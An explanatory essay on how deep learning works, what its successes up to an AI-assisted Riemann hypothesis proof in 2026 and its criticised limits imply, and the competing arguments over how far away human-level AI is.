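# What deep learning's successes and limits say about how far away human-level AI is

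## Deep learning, human-level AI and the question of distance

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Engineers train a neural network with many layers by adjusting its numerical weights to reduce its errors on data or increase the rewards it receives. Between 2012 and 2026, the method's achievements went from labelling photographs to proving a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Researchers, forecasters and philosophers disagree about whether this puts AI close to matching people at intellectual work in general. They disagree partly about what the systems can do and partly about what can be inferred from it.

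### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers (the brightness of pixels, or codes that stand for pieces of words), multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The output goes to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can.

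In the smallest case, a network has one weight, *w*. Suppose it predicts taxi fares by multiplying the length of a trip in kilometres by *w*, which starts at 1, and the only training example is a 2 km trip that cost 6 euros. The first prediction is 2 euros, which is 4 euros too low. Training measures the error as the square of the miss, (2*w* − 6)². The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 4(2*w* − 6), or −16 at the start. A negative slope means a larger weight would reduce the error, so the procedure increases *w* a little. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.60 euros and the miss shrinks to 2.40. Another round takes *w* to 2.28 and the miss to 1.44. After enough rounds, *w* settles at 3.

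In a large network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates this slope for every weight at once, even when there are hundreds of billions of weights. The taxi example also shows how training can go wrong. If the driver actually charges 2 euros to set off and 2 for each kilometre, a weight of 3 fits the one known trip perfectly but gives a fare that is 18 euros too high for a 20 km trip. Training reduces the error on the examples it uses, and whether the network is also accurate on other cases depends on how well the examples represent them.

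Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next piece of a text, across trillions of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the error is large when it gave a low probability to the one that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers. Grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning all help with the prediction, so the weights come to encode a good deal of each.

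Reinforcement learning usually comes next, and it uses a reward where there is no model answer to copy. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Software can score some tasks automatically, millions of times over, by running a program's tests or checking a proof. It can't check a wedding plan this way, which is one reason to expect the resulting abilities to be uneven.

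Scaling means improving a system by using more computing power, data and parameters (the weights) while keeping broadly the same method. It attracted large investment once researchers found that its returns follow a regular curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that the prediction error of language models fell as a power of the computing used, with an exponent of about 0.05. The curve is therefore shallow, since ten times the computing cut the error by roughly 11%. It also describes only error in predicting text, and no accepted formula converts that into the ability to run a laboratory or argue a case in court.

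### The record from 2012 to late 2026

Accounts of deep learning's successes usually start in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 performed many small language tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. In July 2025 an AI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as the philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026).

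Mathematics then moved fastest. FrontierMath is a set of problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, and its hardest problems, Tier 4, are at research level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The first score is from the original 50 problems, and the second is from the 43 that remained after Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. The correction cannot explain much of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a system scoring 5% would have solved fewer than one in ten of the rest.

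In the same months, AI systems solved open problems, whose answers nobody knew beforehand. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a run of results that began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October it released 706 results at once.

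On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at points with real part one half, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers. Where the function equals zero determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper.

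The verification is solid. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain the language and its main mathematical library certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement is the library's existing one, which specialists in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
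- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly that statement and no look-alike.
- Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

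James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, told the BBC that he thinks no human yet understands the whole proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Within days, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter thezvi. Alpöge guided the search, but Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

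According to the BBC's account in Globes, researchers have less confidence in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof than in the Riemann proof, and some complain that the company relied on earlier human work more than it acknowledged. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

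### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI, in the broad sense, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as a capable person. More precise definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects eight definitions of human-level AI and closely related ideas, most of which are called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

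The widest definitions of human-level AI cover all tasks or all occupations. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about both in a 2023 survey. The median date for an even chance of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the date for every occupation was 2116. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap shows how much the wording of the question affects the answer. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time that economic deployment takes, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

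Other definitions exclude physical work. A loose one requires AI to do only most of the work that people can do remotely, through a computer. A stricter one, which Ryan Greenblatt introduced for forecasting, requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" but does not specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems across ten domains drawn from the psychology of intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory.

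In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet rejects counting skills as a measure of intelligence, arguing that a developer with enough data can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it receives. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to do this.

A hypothetical AI system might do most desk jobs, including accounting, translation, programming and contract law, better than most people in those professions, but only after training on millions of worked examples from each. It would meet the loose remote-work definition of human-level AI but fail the all-occupations definition, because it couldn't do physical jobs such as plumbing. It would also fail Chollet's definition, because it couldn't learn a new profession with forty practitioners and no archive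 of past work, whereas a bright graduate would be useful in that profession within a year. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived.

### Years, ideas and computing power

"Far" is as ambiguous as "human-level". Strictly, it refers to the time until human-level AI arrives, but arrival can mean different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it enters widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and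 an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

People also call human-level AI far when they mean that it needs ideas nobody has had yet. But knowing how many ideas are missing is not enough to know how many years it will take to find them, as the Riemann hypothesis illustrates on a small scale. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems because a proof seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. In August Claude improved a known bound on a related question, and Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the techniques involved to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.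 Three months later, the hypothesis had been proved. Tao may have been right about the need for new ideas, and Anthropic about the limits of the techniques, but neither judgement was enough to predict when a proof would come. The case is only weak evidence of how long it would take to find the ideas needed for human-level AI, since those may be of another kind, and the ideas needed for Riemann's problem had taken 167 years to find.

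The remaining sense of distance is missing computing power, which is easier to convert into years if we know how fast computing power is growing. If human-level AI needed a thousand times the computing of today's largest training run, developers would close the gap in four to five years at the growth of four to five times a year that Epoch AI measured in 2024. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, they would need about twenty years. Better algorithms reduce the amount of computing needed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated that amount from the computing capacity of the brain and arrived at a median date of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type give dates around 2030 when they use newer trend data.

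### Two inferences and three camps

Much of the dispute is between two inferences. One is that human-level AI is far away because deep learning still fails at certain things, usually learning from little data, coping with unfamiliar cases or driving a car in all locations. The other infers that it is near from deep learning's successes, such as proving a famous theorem or completing increasingly long software tasks on its own.

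In late November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of "dangerously advanced AI". The mathematician Kit Yates drew a narrower conclusion, about mathematics alone. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour. In the same weeks, thezvi judged AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted there, had found it very hard to get good detective fiction out of the leading models, though the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thought Google's newest model wrote very well. According to Understanding AI, superintelligence may be terrifyingly close, or the ability to solve problems like the Riemann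 hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

Three camps divide over these inferences:

- Sceptics hold that the failures reveal something deep learning lacks, and that human-level AI is therefore distant.
- Optimists hold that the successes and the trends behind them point to human-level AI within years; the name refers to their expectations of speed, since many of them fear the outcome.
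- Agnostics hold that neither the failures nor the successes fix the distance, so that a careful person has to plan for a wide range of dates.

Many people don't fit neatly into one camp. Williams leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Sceptics of this kind accept that capabilities are advancing rapidly and don't confidently predict that deep learning will stall. They question only how fast and far-reaching the consequences will be. Williams adds that he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, and that sceptics must therefore accept that the other side might be right.

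## The case that today's limits put human-level AI far off

The sceptics' case starts from things that deep learning does badly and ends with a distant date. It needs four premises to get there:

- Current systems lack some ability.
- Human-level AI needs that ability.
- More scaling of present methods will not supply it.
- The ideas that would supply it will take a long time to find.

Continual learning means gaining lasting skills from experience after deployment without losing older ones. An AI bookkeeper that forgot each day's corrections overnight would lack this ability, and a firm that had to explain its accounts again every morning would say the job requires it. If a very long prompt listing every past correction were enough, scaling might solve the problem. Otherwise, someone would have to invent a new way of learning, which might take one year or forty. The argument supports a long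 timeline only if all four of its premises hold: today's systems lack the ability, human-level AI requires it, scaling won't provide it, and inventing a method that does will take a long time.

Sceptics have mostly tried to show what today's systems lack and why scaling won't supply it. Few argue in detail that finding it will take a long time, and some expect it to happen fairly soon.

### Marcus's ten concerns

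Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns, which fall into three groups:

- **Learning:** deep learning needs a great deal of data, transfers little of what it learns to new situations and presumes a largely stable world.
- **Reasoning:** it has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, struggles with open-ended inference, makes little use of prior knowledge and doesn't inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
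- **Dependability:** its workings are opaque, its answers cannot be fully trusted and engineers find it hard to build on.

Marcus's main example of poor transfer is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. After four hours of training, a DeepMind network was digging a tunnel through the wall, and a popular video said it had realised this was the best tactic. Marcus replied that it had no concept of a wall or a tunnel. A later DeepMind system that played Breakout well had failed when the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or added a wall in the middle of the screen, though a person who knew the game would hardly have noticed the new paddle height. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found something similar in reading tests. When they inserted a distracting sentence into each passage, such as one about an invented football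 final, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

Hierarchical structure matters because sentences contain phrases within phrases. In one of Marcus's examples, a teenager "who previously crossed the Atlantic" set a flying record. A reader knows that the teenager set the record, even though the word just before "set" is "Atlantic". Marcus argued that networks treat a sentence as a flat sequence and rely on proxies such as a word's position. He cited experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni on recurrent networks, the standard language networks of the time. The networks handled test sentences close to the training sentences, but failed when they had to combine familiar parts in systematically new ways.

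Marcus illustrates the difference between correlation and causation with children's height and vocabulary, which rise together because both increase with age. A network can use one to predict the other without representing why they are linked, but a school that wants to enlarge its pupils' vocabularies needs to know that height does not cause vocabulary growth.

Deep learning systems that handle most cases well make bizarre mistakes on others, which raises concerns about trust. Image networks have mistaken a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator, a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs. People don't make such errors, so a human supervisor would find them hard to anticipate.

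Marcus traced many of these problems to a single weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd number, turning 15 (1111 in binary) into 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last output to switch on. A person would have inferred the rule "repeat the input", but the networks had learned only what worked within the range of their examples. Marcus concluded that general intelligence would require other methods alongside deep learning.

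Nine of Marcus's ten headings contain the words "thus far", and some of the claims under them are out of date. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition, such as "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21. He also knew of nobody who had tried to use deep learning on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now handle both easily. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also hierarchical, with definitions and lemmas nested inside one another across millions of lines. Networks therefore acquired some abilities that Marcus thought would require quite different tools. This doesn't show that scaling alone was responsible, since today's systems also differ from those of 2018 in design and training. His concerns about how much data networks need and about their failures outside the training range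 are still in dispute.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers keep underestimating how hard human-level AI is because of four fallacies.

The first-step fallacy, named by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any progress on a narrow task is a step towards the general kind. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get a few metres closer, but reaching the moon took a method other than climbing. In the same way, a better chess program may contribute nothing to a machine that can run a shop. The objection has less force against language models, because a single network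 now writes essays, explains physics and corrects code, but a method that handles many tasks can still fall short of general intelligence.

Another fallacy is to assume that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. DeepMind's researchers called Go the most challenging of domains. Mitchell cites Marcus's reply that charades, which children play, is far harder for AI than Go, because a player has to act, use language and work out what the others are thinking. Similarly, the Riemann hypothesis was among the hardest problems people had set themselves, but that doesn't make it harder for a machine than organising a house move.

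Mitchell next criticizes "wishful mnemonics", a term that the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976. A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. Names of tests can mislead in the same way. When programs beat the human score on a Stanford question-answering test, CNN Business ran the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The test only required a program to highlight the words in a passage that answered a question. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences had cut accuracy by half on the same test.

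The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton once reasoned that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks had billions, so AI was "a few orders of magnitude off" and better hardware would close the gap. Mitchell replies with research on embodied cognition, which suggests that abstract thinking draws on the brain's systems for sensing and moving, and that reasoning is closely linked to emotion and a sense of self. She doubts that these can be separated. But her evidence is about how people think, and a machine may reach some of the same results by other means. For example, a system without a body has now proved theorems that people couldn't. A body may matter more for common sense about objects and other people, which Mitchell thinks nobody yet knows how to give a machine.

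Mitchell does not estimate when human-level AI will arrive. She compares AI research to alchemy, which produced useful results without a theory to explain them. If she is right that researchers have poor intuitions about how difficult the problems are, confident estimates of five years and fifty years are equally suspect.

### The sceptics' case in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling would produce general intelligence, and that scaling had failed to do so. By his keynote at the Royal Society in London on 2 October 2025, he was calling it a trillion-dollar bet. He summarised the talk in *The Grand AGI Delusion* as one claim, "We aren't close to AGI".

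The trade publication R&D World quotes his main argument, that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that Moore's Law ran out. He saw signs that scaling was fading too in Meta's Llama 4, which "fell off the curve", and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was "just okay" after years of promotion. Two disappointing products are weak evidence that the trend had ended, though he is right that a trend can end at any time. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That progress may owe more to new training methods than to scale, but it was not the stagnation his argument implied.

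Marcus also argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while a language model relies on only one, the prediction of sequences. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, from the newsletter malm, reports that he proposed neurosymbolic AI instead, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. An explicit rule such as *f* = *ma* gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried, and his 1997 networks lacked this generality. The newsletter, written by someone who attended the talk, describes neurosymbolic AI as still elusive as a practical design.

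Parts of it may already be in use. In an interview published as Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus says that the large AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. In the Riemann proof, too, a neural network helped to find the argument and Lean, a symbolic system, checked it. If Marcus is right that symbols were the missing ingredient, this supports his diagnosis but weakens his view that AGI is not close, since companies have begun to add them. In December 2025 he thought language models would probably never bring the revolution their developers had promised but that AGI could, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

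Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI, but proposes a different remedy. He argues that people and animals have a world model, an internal sense of how a situation will develop and how their own actions would change it. Someone who sees a glass near the edge of a table can picture it falling and move it first. Text leaves out most of this knowledge, so LeCun wants networks to learn it from video and other sensory data. An early version of the idea trained a network to predict the next frame of a video. But much of a frame is unpredictable, such as the exact pattern of the broken glass, and training a network to predict such details is wasteful. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun therefore proposed predicting an abstract description of what comes next, such as "the glass breaks and the floor is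 wet", and planning by trying out actions inside the model.

LeCun's remedy is still a form of deep learning. Marcus objected in 2018 that the film-prediction version would still need a lot of data and would still lack explicit variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to any value. Both men think something is missing, but they disagree about what it is. In 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

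Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar figure in October 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. His standard was an AI agent that a firm would hire as it hires an employee or an intern. He listed what the agents of the time lacked:

- general intelligence, which he thought still too weak;
- the ability to handle images, sound and other media well enough;
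- reliable use of a computer;
- continual learning.

Karpathy used sleep to explain why language models do not retain what they learn from one session to the next. During the day, a person builds up a record of what has happened, much like a prompt, and overnight the brain seems to distil part of it into lasting memory. A language model has no such stage and begins each session with the same weights. Karpathy also found reinforcement learning crude. A system may try a mathematics problem a hundred times, and training then reinforces every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including the wrong turns. A person would look back and work out which steps had helped.

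Karpathy had found another weakness while writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot from scratch. AI coding tools kept trying to replace his own routine for synchronizing eight processors with the standard one. He concluded that the models were poor at writing code unlike anything already on the internet. AI research depends on such code, which was one reason he expected slower progress than people who think AI will soon automate that research. The millions of lines in the Riemann proof are now partial evidence against a general version of this complaint. The evidence is only partial because a program can check a proof automatically but can't check whether code does what Karpathy intended.

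*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by an author at a New Delhi law firm, lists twenty-three requirements that Bakshi says scaling won't meet. One is symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. Bakshi argues that an agent without it could not be a witness or a party to a contract. Bakshi holds that the requirements belong to different levels of description, such as computation, evolution, law and economics, and that progress at one level does not carry over to the others. The argument borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that concepts in one science often have no translation into a lower-level one. Coins, shells and bank entries, for example, are all money but have no physical property in common.

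However, Fodor's point is about explanation and does not show that each level needs separate engineering. Evolution shaped bodies and brains, and law and markets followed without needing a separate mutation for each. Bakshi acknowledges that some of the twenty-three may be reducible to others or solvable by designs already in development, and discusses only six in full.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, names three properties that would bridge the gap between narrow and general AI. Scaling has done very well on coverage, the range of tasks a system can handle. It has done less well on adapting to a task without human help, because people still choose the prompts and the training settings. Kriuk thinks scaling has contributed almost nothing to the third property, a system's ability to change its own structure, since a large language model facing a problem that suits a decision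 tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) does not turn into one. But the model can write a decision tree as a program and run it, much as an accountant can use a spreadsheet without rewiring their brain. It therefore isn't clear that general intelligence needs this third property.

### The claim that general AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no computer will ever reproduce general intelligence. Computers can only run mathematical models, they say, and mathematics can only partly model complex systems such as the human mind and its surroundings, which keep evolving and never settle into a stable pattern. If they are right, there is no missing idea that would make human-level AI possible.

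Their main premise is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged across many players, money grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, players who began with 100 euros have about 13,000 euros on average, because of a lucky few, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

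Landgrebe and Smith argue that no amount of training data can be adequate. A machine learning system that does well in training is statistically guaranteed to do well in use only if both sets of cases come from the same distribution. Life is non-ergodic, they say, so it will always produce cases from a different distribution.

The gamble shows a gap in this reasoning. Although it is non-ergodic, its odds never change, so a learner could estimate them from past rounds and do well. A player who staked only a quarter of their money each round would typically gain about 0.6% a round instead of losing 5%. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. They may be right, but then the obstacle is complexity or change, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that either is present.

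The best-known reply to Landgrebe and Smith is an argument from computability that a computer could do whatever a brain does. The brain is a physical system, and according to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch formulated in 1985, a universal computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could obtain. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's course through life and could not predict an open environment. They reject the idea that the mind is non-physical.

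This answer works against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle. It doesn't show that general AI is impossible, because intelligence doesn't have to come from a complete model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and evolution produced the brain without equations. Training also sets a network's weights without anyone writing down a theory of language. Landgrebe and Smith count those weights as a model too, and deny that training could ever make one good enough. But a method may succeed without a guarantee, as people do in situations they had no guarantee of handling well.

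Landgrebe and Smith also expect machines to be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material. A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count against this, because no training material has contained one. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and is not a complex system in their sense, but that would limit their claim to settings such as conversation, business and politics.

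### New ideas, or a long wait as well

The sceptics differ most over time.

| Sceptic | What is missing | How long it will take |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Symbolic rules alongside networks | AGI is "not close" |
| Mitchell | Common sense, and perhaps a body | Longer than researchers tend to think |
| LeCun | A world model | Several years to a decade, as of 2024 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning and other abilities | About a decade, as of 2025 |
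| Bakshi | Up to twenty-three separate properties | Longer than believers in scaling expect |
| Kriuk | Systems that adapt their own structure | An intermediate stage has to come first |
| Landgrebe and Smith | An adequate model of complex systems | Never |

Mitchell, LeCun and Kriuk argue that new ideas are needed, but they don't commit to a wait of many decades. In 2018 Marcus also argued only that new ideas were needed, and he has since added that AGI is not close. Bakshi also expects a longer wait. Karpathy's forecast of a decade is long only compared with the industry forecasts he was answering, which he thought were too optimistic. His forecast points to about 2035, twelve years before the median date for AI doing all tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues. He also expects that AI will most likely still be a giant neural network then, trained in broadly the same way as today's.

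The arguments that finding new approaches will take a long time are weak. In 2018 Marcus feared that researchers would get stuck refining one accessible kind of model and neglect riskier ideas. That could cause delay, although funding for language models also pays for many people to look for alternatives. Karpathy called his estimate of a decade an intuition, formed over about fifteen years of watching predictions succeed and fail. Patel acknowledged to him that he had no basis for saying whether continual learning would take five, ten or fifty years.

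Karpathy's history of the field shows how much the wait for human-level AI depends on the number of ideas still missing. He counted two or three upheavals in fifteen years, or one every five to seven and a half. At that rate, one more would take five to seven and a half years, and four would take twenty to thirty.

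## Why neither limits nor successes fix the distance

Karpathy's arithmetic works only if someone can count the ideas that are still missing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that nobody can. To know that AGI is decades away, he reasoned, researchers would have to know which ideas they lack and how hard each one is to find, and they are unlikely to know that until they have them all. He thought the best forecasters would say that AGI could come tomorrow or in several decades, and would still be saying so shortly before it came, but he didn't claim that it was near.

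### Flight and nuclear energy

Yudkowsky points out that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that if people on the verge of success could not tell how close they were, outsiders have even less chance. The best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough comes, but most opinions about its timing come from people who know less.

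Wilbur's remark is genuine, though it comes from his own later recollection. The collection Great Aviation Quotes traces it to a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908. In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled saying that people would fly one day but that "it would not be within our lifetime". He was 34 when he made the prediction, so the two versions mean much the same. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years.

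The brothers knew a good deal about what they still needed. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, researchers of the time recognised that they needed wings that could lift the machine, an engine to drive it and a way to control it. Wilbur thought that existing data on wings were good enough to start from and that the car industry would produce a light engine, so he concentrated on control. In 1899 he found a solution in twisting the wings. In May 1900 he wrote that he had been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

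Wilbur calculated that the 1900 glider would carry a pilot in a wind of about 21 miles an hour, with the wings tilted at three degrees. It needed more than 25 miles an hour and a tilt of almost twenty degrees. A larger glider also produced too little lift in 1901, and Wilbur made his gloomy prediction after that trip. The brothers then tested model wings in a wind tunnel. According to NASA, the tests gave them the most detailed data in the world on wing design. They used the data to build a much better glider, which led directly to the powered machine of 1903.

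The case therefore supports Yudkowsky about dates more than about steps. Wilbur could list the problems and knew which one had gone wrong, but he badly misjudged how long fixing it would take. His forecast seems to have followed his latest results, from confidence in 1900 to despair in 1901. AI researchers are in a worse position to forecast because they don't agree on what the problems are. Marcus, LeCun and Karpathy each name different missing pieces.

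Fermi's case needs more correction. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split further atoms. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about the idea. In this account, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and, when Rabi pressed him, put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%.

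Fermi doubted that a splitting uranium atom would release enough neutrons, which he could test by measurement. By March 1939 his experiments and Szilard's had both confirmed that about two neutrons came out for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy. His estimate was out of date within about two months of the news that uranium could be split. It was also a 10% probability and not a date, so the result does not prove it was wrong. Yudkowsky believed that Fermi said a year later that useful nuclear energy was fifty years off, but he gave no source, so this second remark is weak evidence.

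Szilard, moreover, did see what was coming. Yudkowsky replies that in any period some people say a breakthrough is close and others say it is far, and the public can't tell which of them knows. This is fair, but it is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can know.

Yudkowsky's other nuclear example shows how a forecast can mislead even when its technical judgement is right. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he meant with the means and knowledge of the time. Physicists then had to split atoms by laboriously bombarding them with particles, and he was right about that method. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers make the same mistake when they report how hard their work is. In 2017 he asked on Twitter how far back one had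 to go before a single computer science student could now reproduce, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. Researchers therefore judge difficulty by their current tools, even though the date of human-level AI depends on tools that don't exist yet.

### Why there may be no agreed warning

Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of AGI itself would work as a fire alarm for AGI. His argument begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. People hesitate to look frightened when others seem calm, and a fire alarm removes the embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows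 that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky thought there would be warning signs of AGI, but that people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

He thought researchers' own criteria made this likely. They would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it with their current tools, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once an AI impressed them as intelligent in conversation. The people at the leading project would see how to build AGI only very late, and everyone else later still. The work might never stop feeling difficult for people whose job is to do what nobody has yet done. Chatbots have since impressed many people as intelligent in conversation, but people still disagree about whether AGI is close.

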